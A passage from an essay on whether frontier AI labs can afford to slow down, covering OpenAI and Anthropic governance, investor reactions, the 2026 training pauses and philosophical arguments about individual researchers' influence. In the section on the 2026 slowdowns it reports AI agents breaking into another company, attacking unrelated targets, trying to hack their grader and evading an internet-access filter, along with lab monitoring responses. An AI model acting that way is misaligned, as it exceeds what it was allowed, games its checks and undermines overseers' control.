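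The recapitalisation that followed in October 2025 turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the shares, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation appoints the directors of the business and can remove them. Under commitments to the two attorneys general, directors must consider only the mission when they decide safety and security questions, and a committee of the Foundation has the formal power to stop a model's release. The committee would still need the cooperation of staff and Microsoft, which the board also needed in 2023.

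Anthropic built defences against investor pressure into its share structure before it listed. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, describes several classes of stock with very different powers.

- Class A is the stock the public can buy. However many of these shares exist, they carry 49.9% of the votes.
- Class F is a single share that belongs to a company owned by the seven co-founders. It carries 50.1% of the votes and no right to profits.
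- Class T is a single share that belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. It lets them elect and remove a majority of the directors.

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Anthropic told buyers of Class A stock they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. Shareholders cannot vote Dario Amodei out for delaying a model. The founders' share lapses once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained at the company for 90 days. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, which would make a quick takeover of the board harder.

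The Trust arrangement does little to force the chief executive to delay a training run. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the Trust cannot dismiss him itself. It would have to choose directors willing to do so, and the article describes no power for the trustees to veto a training run. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He also thinks the trustees make a good governance body but not an AI safety body. One is a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, another is a physicist who advises the government on national security, and the chair runs a global health organisation.

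Public-benefit status also gives directors wide discretion. Anthropic's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. Delaware law generally protects directors who do this in good faith and without a conflict of interest, and only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue over how they do it. Directors can therefore approve an expensive delay with little risk of a lawsuit, but a member of the public who thinks Anthropic is moving too fast cannot sue under the statute.

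Premise 2 therefore fails as a claim about shareholders' legal rights, at least at Anthropic. It could still hold, because companies can put pressure on Anthropic without voting. Amazon and Google each hold a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, mostly or wholly without votes. Both also supply Anthropic's compute and sell their own models. The buyers in the $26 billion private placement that accompanied the listing included Nvidia, Broadcom, AMD and the chip manufacturer TSMC, all of which profit when labs buy more computing hardware. According to The New Republic, two business customers account for about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue. Any of these companies could make a long slowdown painful for Anthropic. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum from before the listing, argues that fundraising and competition drive Anthropic's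 decisions more than its formal safety governance does.

Anthropic's founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares in the company. This reduces their personal gain from a high share price, though a founder who hopes to fund good causes with the shares still has a reason to want them to be valuable.

The founders of Meta and Google have enough votes to overrule other shareholders. Mark Zuckerberg holds about 61% of the votes at Meta with about 13% of the shares, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold just over half the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent. In 2022 Meta's share price fell by nearly two-thirds, partly because investors disliked Zuckerberg's spending on virtual reality. He cut 11,000 jobs that November, but the virtual reality division lost more money in 2023 than in 2022. A founder with that much control could delay a model for safety, or race when other shareholders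 would prefer not to. The preferences of a few people therefore matter a great deal at such companies, which counts against the claim in premise 3 that a lab makes the same choices whoever works there.

### What Anthropic told investors about safety

Anthropic's prospectus contains more than 90 pages of risk factors. It warned investors that safety measures could slow the company relative to its competitors, that other companies may not adopt similar measures, and that its public-benefit purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities at shareholders' expense. But it also warned that failing to manage safety risks could hurt its brand and finances, and that new models could develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

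These warnings give Anthropic's leaders a little more legal freedom to delay a model, because an investor who has read that a delay is possible will struggle to argue later that the company misled anyone.

Mowshowitz is less reassured. He thinks Anthropic understates its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety and treats limits on pace as something the whole industry must adopt together. He also concludes that its business plan depends on AI that improves its successors, and that the company tells investors it will lose to its rivals without such AI. Amodei gave the public a different message on 19 November, the day the shares began trading. He promised to take as long as necessary over training and deployment and not to "bend to either business or political pressure", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

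Eleven days later, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay its next pretraining run. The delay fits the promise better than it fits Mowshowitz's prediction that Anthropic would not slow down alone. But it was a small departure, and Anthropic had just raised more than $100 billion, which is when a chief executive under pressure from investors would find it easiest to be cautious.

### Whether customers and investors punish caution

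Customers hardly reacted to the pledges Amodei made in September, judging by revenue. *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), another German market report, cites an estimate by the broker GF Securities that Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $81 billion by the end of October. Annualised third-quarter revenue was about $68 billion. If the estimate is right, customers were spending more after the pledges than before.

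This is weak evidence that caution has no commercial cost, because the pledges took nothing away from Claude's users. Outside evaluators don't make a model slower or less useful. The third quarter, when growth slowed after releases that users disliked, is better evidence about customers. They seem to react to the product they have, so a delayed training run would cost the lab revenue only in the months when the new model would otherwise have been on sale.

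Investors could read the warnings about safety and the limits on their votes from 26 October, before the listing. They still paid $83 a share, above the initial range of $70 to $78, and bought more shares than Anthropic had first planned to sell. The valuation was lower than the $2 trillion discussed in early October, but the companies and banks involved gave no sign that safety policy was the reason. Shareholders also do not seem to demand much compensation for having no say. Lichtenberg cites data from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, on technology companies that have listed since 1980. Over their first three years, those with more than one class of stock beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points, while those with a single class did slightly worse than comparable shares. The structure itself may not have caused the difference, because strong companies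 can insist on such terms more easily than weak ones.

The shares then moved sharply in both directions. They closed at just over $97 on the first day, 17% above the offer price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). On 24 November, the day of a report about fears among staff, they briefly traded below $83, and the next day they touched $73.85. *Anthropic-Aktie* gives no cause for the fall. By the close on Friday 27 November they had recovered to $91.88, about 24% above the low, without any announced change in the company's safety policy. Swings this large within three days make the share price a poor measure of what investors think of any one piece of news.

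Anthropic announced the delay on Monday 30 November. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened. They ended the day at $106.45, up 15.9%. The rise may not mean that investors reward caution, because several other things that happened that day or just before it could also have affected the price.

- MSCI, a company that compiles stock indices, added the shares to its global indices at the close of trading, which obliged funds that track them to buy.
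- Rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption.
- Some traders believed that November revenue had beaten expectations.

Index funds do most of their buying near the close, so the opening rise measures the reaction to the delay somewhat better than the full day's gain does. It is still an imperfect measure, because the rumours were already circulating and other traders could buy ahead of the funds. *Anthropic-Aktie* mentions another explanation, that a company that puts safety before speed may fare better with regulators, but describes this as interpretation, not evidence. On Tuesday the shares fell by about 2%.

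Investors are unlikely to have regarded the delay as a disaster, because only even larger good news could have offset a large negative reaction. Good news could easily have offset a modest one, though. Their reaction also concerned only a six-week delay at a company with ample cash.

Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day in February 2023, after an advertisement for Bard, the chatbot it had hurried out in response to ChatGPT, contained a factual error. Investors may have been reacting to Google's haste or to signs that it was behind, so the drop doesn't show how they would respond to a lab that slowed down. When Microsoft announced in November 2023 that it was hiring Altman, its shares closed at a record high. That suggests investors valued access to the people who build frontier models, which gives those people some leverage over any lab that needs investors' money.

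## What happened when labs did slow down

Until February 2026, Anthropic had a written promise to pause if necessary, even if other labs did not. The first version of its responsible scaling policy, from September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels and required the company to pause scaling or delay a release whenever it could build stronger models before it could meet the precautions for their level.

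### How Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause

Anthropic had begun to loosen the policy before 2026. In 2023 it committed to defining level 4 by the time it reached level 3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under level 3 protections, after its evaluators found that the model might help novices build biological weapons. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the policy then in force gave general capability thresholds for level 4 but not the detailed warning-sign tests that Anthropic had promised. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 version was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked.

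Under version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and relies heavily on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Anthropic defended the change with a version of premise 1, adding that a careful developer that stops alone can no longer do safety research on the newest models.

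Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI regulation, thinks the companies themselves are to blame for this. According to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, he told Axios that they had stalled regulation for years and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. Some people who promoted scaling policies in 2023 hoped that voluntary practice would set a minimum standard for regulation, but a long voluntary pause was not one of their main goals.

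The rewrite is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders believe premise 1. It is weaker evidence that the premise is true, since a company that wants to keep building has an obvious reason to believe it. The new condition matches Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which the size of a leading developer's lead limits how much safety it can maintain. Later in 2026, Anthropic accepted delays that it had not promised.

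### The slowdowns of 2026

The table lists seven occasions on which a leading lab held something back.

| Slowdown | Length | Trigger | What rivals did meanwhile | What the lab gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back Mythos | February to June | The model's hacking ability | OpenAI released GPT-5.5 | Part of a lead of several months |
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks in summer; its largest run waited until 28 August | A break-in by its agents, and internal tests of Astra | Meta sped up; Anthropic also slowed | Research time, and computing power for monitoring |
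| Anthropic pauses some training environments | Several weeks in summer | Unauthorised actions by Claude | OpenAI also slowed | New product features, and the usual work of about 150 engineers |
| OpenAI halts training and evaluation of its most capable models | Open-ended when announced in September | An agent that got past limits on internet access | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 | Unspecified competitive ground |
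| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | No October release | Internal tests | Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November | Sales of one model |
| Anthropic delays pretraining | At least six weeks, November to January | Its own choice | Too early to say | Up to six weeks of progress on its next model |
| Anthropic keeps new frontier models out of capabilities research | 14 days for each model | Its own choice | Too early to say | Two weeks of help from its best model |

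In every case the company's own leaders decided to slow down, and no regulator or court ordered them to. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group drawn from across the company recommends safeguards, the leadership can approve or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the result. An insider who sits on that group, or who runs the tests it relies on, can influence a pause without the authority to order one.

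OpenAI's August slowdown had two causes. In July, during a test of their hacking ability, a swarm of its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei describes agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Then, on 7 August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities after internal evaluations of the unreleased Astra. OpenAI defines a critical model as one that can plan and carry out novel attacks on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. It said that Astra had no part in the break-in. The slowdown followed OpenAI's existing framework, which requires safeguards during the development of a critical model, whether or not the company plans to release it.

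OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that, immediately after the break-in, the company stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters on any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a restricted route for running code, then reviewed the remaining jobs one by one. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning on its newest models intended for release while engineers tested and hardened the training environments. On 18 August many Astra jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and OpenAI put safety research first in the queue.

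Some of the demands on computing power and staff continued after the pause. OpenAI now monitors all tool-using reinforcement learning for its stronger models, and estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models do. When the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who must stop the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Heath (2026) also reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had shifted resources towards safety.

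Anthropic paused some training environments after incidents of its own that summer, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). During the pause, it installed real-time monitoring and strengthened its sandboxes, the isolated systems where models run code. It also moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams and gave pretraining researchers security work. Product teams stopped developing new features.

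OpenAI's September halt was broader. The Press Trust of India linked it to an agent in a training run that evaded a filter on internet access on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Days later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The line continued, since a chart that OpenAI published in November includes GPT-6.2 and an even stronger internal model.

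No incident prompted Anthropic's November delay. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presents it as one of several voluntary steps towards the laws he wants. The company wanted time to protect its model weights better and to improve alignment. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, and was moving more than 100 others. It has also begun to require tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. If the improvements fall short in January, it will postpone the pretraining run again. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models but kept updating the Mythos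 and Fable models it already sold.

### What the record does to premise 1

Rivals did keep releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the incident that the Press Trust of India described. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back. In 2022 Anthropic also held back its first Claude, for fear of starting an arms race, and released it only after OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. In Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*, Amodei says that the world probably gained a few months and that the choice had a clear business cost.

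So a lab that slows down does lose ground, as premise 1 predicts. But the objection holds only if the loss is too large for any lab to accept, and these losses weren't. Both companies were still at the frontier in November, and Anthropic had no trouble selling its shares even though it had slowed down several times since 2022.

The evidence is limited because the pauses were short and the labs didn't really slow down alone. The record includes no halt of six months or a year, and OpenAI and Anthropic both restricted training during the same summer. The LessWrong commenter RogerDearnaley, replying to StanislavKrym, estimates that safety problems slowed OpenAI in the autumn by about as much as Anthropic's six weeks. If he is right, Anthropic may have lost little ground to its nearest rival through the November delay. Neither company claims it slowed down because the other did, so this is not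 the conditional cooperation in Fudenberg and Koh's model, though it would have had a similar effect on the race.

A pause after an incident is also weaker evidence of a lab's freedom to slow down than a voluntary pause. A company whose agents have just broken into another firm must fix security holes and deal with regulators, and continuing could be more expensive than pausing. The Mythos hold and the November delay are better evidence, because no accident had forced Anthropic to act. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is cautious even about Amodei's general claim to have given up revenue and lead for the mission. He thinks Anthropic sometimes makes a near-term sacrifice to do the right thing, sometimes does not, and is sometimes forced to act by circumstances.

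### What a six-week delay costs

Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Anthropic estimated in June that horizons were doubling about every four months. At that rate, a rival's horizon would grow by roughly 27% during a six-week delay (2^(42/122) ≈ 1.27, counting four months as 122 days).

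Suppose the lab that delays is three months ahead of a rival whose best model can handle ten-hour tasks. The leader's model can then handle tasks of about 16.8 hours. Six weeks later, the rival's model can handle 12.7-hour tasks. If the leader has made no progress in that time, its lead has shrunk by 46%, to about 1.6 months. If the two labs had started level, the rival would now be 27% ahead in task length. The same delay would shrink a lead of six to twelve months over a Chinese competitor by between 12% and 23%.

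The 27% depends on the doubling time. It would be 38% if horizons doubled every three months and 17% if they doubled every six. The share of the lead doesn't depend on the doubling time, but it does depend on some strong assumptions:

- the rival keeps to its trend and does not slow down as well;
- a run that starts six weeks late produces a finished model six weeks late;
- the delayed lab learns nothing useful in the meantime.

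The last assumption is false, since Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research and development. Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, allows for this in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Using its model, his group estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, about a twentieth of the delay's length, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate.

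His figure is about when dangerous capabilities arrive, not how many customers Anthropic loses by having its next model later. Still, a delay that sets progress back a few days gives rivals little chance to overtake, so premise 1 hardly applies to it. Such a delay also gives the world very little extra time, so most of its value must come from better security and alignment work during those six weeks.

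Lifland expects the 14-day rule to have a larger effect than the pretraining delay. If Anthropic kept to it the whole time AI is taking over AI research, his group's model predicts that full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. The rule applies to every new frontier model, so it slows the process by which each model helps build its successor, whereas the pretraining delay happens once. Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that a rule of that length, starting in January 2027 and covering every incremental improvement, would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. He stresses that all these figures are medians of wide ranges.

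The faster research moves, the more progress a lab loses by pausing. In November METR estimated, after examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff, that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI. At that pace, a lab that stopped entirely for six weeks would lose about as much progress as it would have lost in twelve weeks the year before. If its rivals have sped up too, they would gain correspondingly more during the pause.

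### Whether outsiders can verify a delay

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November start date or is likely to see when the run begins, and that Anthropic alone decides when the security work is good enough. The company had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its October prospectus, listed among the risks to investors. Tech Trenches concludes that the schedule did change, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but points out that the dates still come from Anthropic alone.

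One commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that the delay could be real but mean little, because Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one generation of models and would then spend the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Some replied that a fake pause would be an outrageous breach and that someone on the staff would report it, and others that Anthropic would be sacrificing its reputation for a small gain. The first reply relies mainly on employees and assumes that enough of them know the training schedule and would risk their jobs to report a fake pause.

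The 14-day rule has a similar weakness. It exempts security and safety research, and Anthropic itself decides which research is exempt and which counts as capabilities research. Either kind can serve both purposes, as Rogero argued about reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Outside evaluators could settle some of these doubts. Amodei says that Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators, and METR's November estimate shows that a company can let outsiders examine its internal rate of progress. But METR was measuring speed, not trying to certify a pause. Verification is harder when rivals have to trust one another. In a June post quoted in The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO*, Anthropic wrote that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that a lab that quietly continued could take the lead.

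Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that the summer's pauses were a good first step but that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions. He also thought the companies were not making full use of the time, because serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing.

### Whether one country can slow down long enough

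Amodei argued in September that an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels would greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment. In his second essay, he says US models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. The slowdown he wants could therefore use up the whole lead unless China slowed as well.

Lifland thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years, and that nobody is close to knowing with confidence how to align a superintelligent system. The US lead is much shorter than that, so a domestic slowdown cannot be enough. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US is serious, and then try to negotiate an international deal. If China were determined to race regardless, he would have the US resume as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

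Amodei rejects a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He would try to lengthen the lead over China by limiting its access to advanced chips, and he also supports talks with Beijing. RogerDearnaley thinks the lead may already be growing, since US companies have made it harder for Chinese developers to train on the outputs of American models. The two positions differ mainly over how long alignment will take, and no pause so far has been long enough to provide evidence about that.

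### Attempts to change the race

Several lab leaders have concluded that it is better to change the rules of the race than to slow down under the existing ones. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) reports that Anthropic called in June for the major labs to slow or pause frontier research, only days after it had reportedly filed confidentially for its stock market listing. In September, Ghaffary and Metz's *OpenAI open to slowing cutting-edge AI, CEO Sam Altman tells staff* reported that Altman had raised the possibility of slowing down alongside several other labs and had warned that some might refuse.

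Amodei's September plan called for outside evaluators, common limits and agreements with authoritarian governments. The November essay turns part of the plan into proposals for legislation. Developers would have to assess a frontier model's risks when they start training it, when they begin using it internally and when they release it. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models. Authorities could block training or release if a model's safeguards were inadequate for its capabilities. A federal law would set minimum requirements, and states could usually impose stricter ones.

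Lifland supports most of this but doubts the last mechanism, because it depends on officials judging whether safeguards are good enough while the science of assessing risk is immature. He prefers a cap on the computing power companies devote to AI research.

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki proposes basing shared limits instead on how well a model predicts text after pretraining. Perplexity measures a model's average uncertainty about the next token (a word or piece of a word), so a lower score means better prediction. On OpenAI's main test set, the logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability a model gave the correct next token rose from about 37% to 40% and then 47%.

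Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at scores between 0.68 and 0.70, or about 50% on the same conversion, though he does not know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a limit that none will cross until they have reached a specific milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to reading a model's written reasoning. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he names no first limit or date.

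Pachocki acknowledges that the measure leaves out a great deal. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* notes that the score changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training and from teaching models to reason at length. A limit on perplexity would not have restricted any of that work, or the reinforcement learning that OpenAI paused in August.

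Scores are also hard to compare between companies, because they use different training data and test sets and divide text into tokens differently. OpenAI measures its score on internal code, which outsiders can't use to check a rival. PYMNTS reports that Microsoft's AI chief has similar doubts. Even so, publishing the figures gave competitors and the public information about OpenAI's progress that they would otherwise have had to guess. Fudenberg and Koh's model supports this kind of disclosure.

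On 30 November, the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose limiting how far AI exceeds human intelligence and requiring labs to demonstrate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. They say that OpenAI paused in September "at a real competitive cost", without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards, and that shared standards would stop caution from putting a company at a disadvantage. This is the same complaint as premise 1, but OpenAI had slowed down anyway. Altman and Brockman treat the disadvantage as a reason to bind every lab, which differs from the conclusion in Anthropic's February policy.

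Getting everyone to agree on pacing will be hard. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reports that Altman took employees through three proposals the industry had discussed, and expects OpenAI to find pacing difficult even before it tries to win over its rivals. Meta is one obvious obstacle, since PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasts Meta's acceleration with OpenAI's August pause.

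US antitrust law is another obstacle. It forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a pact to delay better products looks much like a pact to restrict supply. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. A company may slow down on its own, and competitors may lobby together for a statute that slows them all. A private agreement among labs to hold back is much riskier, though it would address premise 1 most directly. This legal risk partly explains why both companies ask for public standards.

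Amodei also relies on what he calls the "Race to the Top", which needs no agreement. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He admits that the method works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is therefore running two races at once, and that this is a bad trade-off if the safety standard at the top is still far too low. He also suspects that some candidates praise Anthropic's practices to seem a good cultural fit, which would mislead its rivals about what recruits care about.

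## Whether someone else would do the same: replaceable researchers and replaceable companies

Premise 3 of the objection is that a lab makes the same choices no matter who works there. In 2026 the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down without being ordered to by a regulator, so competition had evidently left them some choice. A defender of the objection can reply that other people in the same jobs would have done much the same, and that this is even more true of a researcher several levels below them.

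### What a market pressure settles

"The Market as Prison" (1982), by the political scientist Charles Lindblom, explains how a market can constrain people who never receive an order. Many reforms automatically trigger a punishment, such as unemployment or a sluggish economy, according to Farrelly's short commentary *Lindblom on The Market As Prison* (2007). Farrelly's example is a government that doubles the minimum wage overnight. Employers would probably cut jobs without having to conspire, because each would only be responding to higher costs. Ministers can foresee this, so they don't try it. Farrelly adds that the market represses change but does not completely stop it.

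Lindblom's mechanism explains why governments don't double the minimum wage overnight, but not why one government raises it by 3% and another by 6%, or why the rise comes in April and not October. Structural explanations typically account for what tends to happen to anyone in a certain position, and they are compatible with many particular outcomes. Competition may well explain why frontier labs release new models every few months and why none has stopped for a year. It does much less to explain why Anthropic held Mythos back for four months and not two, or why OpenAI uses about 20% as much computing power on monitoring as on the models it monitors, when it could have settled for 5%.

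Those details affect how much harm a model does. Suppose competition guarantees that some lab will soon build a model that can break into hospital computer systems. Hospitals are much safer with three months to repair their software than with no warning. Someone inside the lab who secures those three months has not prevented the outcome the structural explanation predicts, but has reduced the damage.

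A lab's leaders also hold back from a precaution because they expect rivals or customers to punish the lab for it, and they may overestimate that punishment. Staff who estimate how long a test will take, or how customers will react to a stricter filter, therefore influence how much punishment the leaders expect.

So premise 3 is false if it means that competition determines every choice. But it may still be that no individual can influence the choices competition leaves open, either because someone else would do the same work or because one person's contribution is too small to matter. Philosophers have studied these two separate claims for decades.

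### The weapons scientist's excuse

In his 1975 essay "It makes no difference whether or not I do it" (published in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, 2003), Jonathan Glover analyses the excuse of a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that if he refuses, someone else will do it. Glover approaches the case as a consequentialist, judging acts by their results, so he can't simply reply that the work is wrong in itself.

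He also rejects the question of what would happen if everyone did the same. A full description of the scientist's act must include that an equally qualified person would take his place if he refused. If every scientist in exactly that position accepted the job, the results would be no different, so the question reduces to the consequences of one person's choice.

Glover looks instead for consequences that the scientist has left out. If the scientist turns the job down, he can look for the most useful project available, whereas a rival who misses out on the job may do nothing especially useful, because the other applicants are probably not choosing jobs by their social value. A refusal on principle may also make the work slightly less respectable among his colleagues. If he accepts the job and plans to work slowly, he will have to deceive people constantly, and Glover doubts that anyone can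 confine that habit to one part of life.

These considerations usually count against taking the job, but Glover doesn't claim that they always outweigh the excuse. A scientist with little standing, a large family and almost no prospect of other work might still be justified.

Rogero considers the same excuse from engineers at frontier labs, who say that someone less concerned about safety would take their place. He accepts that this may be true, but he wouldn't want humanity's future to depend on his not being too good at his job. His objection applies to an engineer who joins a team that makes models more capable and hopes to be a little less effective than a replacement, but not to one who joins to build safeguards and helps by doing the job well.

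### Contributions too small to notice

Glover also examines the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter. Sometimes a contribution only seems too small because the problem is so large. A donation that saves one person from famine makes an enormous difference to that person, even though the famine continues.

In other cases the effect on any one person really is tiny. Glover distinguishes two kinds of threshold, and *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of Pomona College course notes, describes them in his terms. An absolute threshold is a sharp boundary between outcomes, as in an election. If one candidate has 1,000 votes, a rival loses with 999 and wins with 1,001, and votes that don't move the rival across that boundary change nothing. A discrimination threshold is the point at which people can notice a gradually growing difference. Someone who runs an electric heater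 during a power shortage might lengthen everyone's blackout by a hundredth of a second. Nobody notices, but the more people do it, the longer the blackout lasts.

Counting the second kind of contribution as zero would be a mistake. Glover imagines 100 armed bandits who raid a village where 100 people are each eating a plate of 100 beans. If each bandit takes one bean from every plate, no villager would notice any one bandit's theft, but together the bandits take everyone's lunch. Glover applies what he calls the principle of divisibility and concludes that each bandit has done a hundredth of the total harm.

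The choice to release a model on a given date is like an election, because the lab either goes ahead or doesn't. The quality of a filter against misuse is more like the blackout, because it can change by small amounts. Suppose users make a million dangerous requests a year and the filter wrongly lets through 1% of them. An engineer who cuts the error rate to 0.9% stops another 1,000 requests a year without having to persuade the chief executive. In gradual work like this, a single researcher does make a difference, unless someone else would have made the same improvement.

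### The chance of tipping a decision

Yes-or-no decisions are harder, because most people who try to influence them make no difference. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, argues that a small chance of making a large difference can make up for this. His example is a butcher who orders a new crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. Most purchases don't change how many chickens farms raise. But a customer who doesn't know the running total has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 birds, so buying one chicken adds, on average, one chicken to the number ordered. The same is true for any crate size, because a 1 in T chance of triggering an order for T chickens averages out to one chicken.

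Kagan allows an exception for customers with special information. If someone knew for certain that exactly 66 other chickens would sell that day, buying the 67th would trigger nothing, and the expected effect would be zero.

Budolfson (2018) argues in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* that this exception is much closer to the normal case than Kagan thinks. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month. He always sells between 14,000 and 16,000 and gets rid of the rest cheaply. If he ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. Kagan's reasoning suggests that each purchase leads, on average, to about one extra shirt. But the chance that sales will reach exactly 18,001 is almost zero, so one purchase has almost no expected effect. Budolfson concludes that the chance of triggering a change depends much more on how far the situation is from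 the tipping point than on how many people are involved. In real supply chains, spare stock and waste absorb small changes.

Suppose a lab's leaders ask 100 senior staff about a release and will postpone it if at least 30 object. One researcher's objection changes the decision only if exactly 29 of the other 99 object.

| What the researcher knows about the other 99 | Chance of being pivotal |
|---|---|
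| Nothing, so any number of objectors is equally likely | 1% |
| Each has a 30% chance of objecting | About 9% |
| Each has a 10% chance of objecting | About 1 in 18 million |

If a postponement prevented harm worth 1,000 units, the expected value of objecting would be 10 units in the first row, about 87 in the second and practically zero in the third. Kagan's kind of estimate can therefore be too low or too high. The calculation understates the third value because it assumes that staff decide independently. Colleagues who see the same alarming test result may change their minds together, which makes an unexpectedly large number of objectors more likely.

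Budolfson's argument also weakens the case based on pressure on the lab. Customers and investors have tipping points too, so if a lab is some distance from losing a major customer or a funding round, one extra day of testing is very unlikely to trigger the loss. The buffers that keep one employee's objection from having an effect can also keep one employee's precaution from harming the lab. A defender of premise 3 who uses Budolfson to dismiss individual researchers therefore has to accept that small precautions are usually safe for the company.

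### Who would have taken the job

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2014) describes a charity worker called Sophie who saves ten lives a week. If she had turned the job down, the charity would have hired someone slightly less effective, who would have saved nine, so he concludes that Sophie makes a difference of one life a week. He uses the example to argue that many graduates would do more good by earning a high salary and giving much of it away, since whoever would otherwise have earned that salary probably wouldn't donate it.

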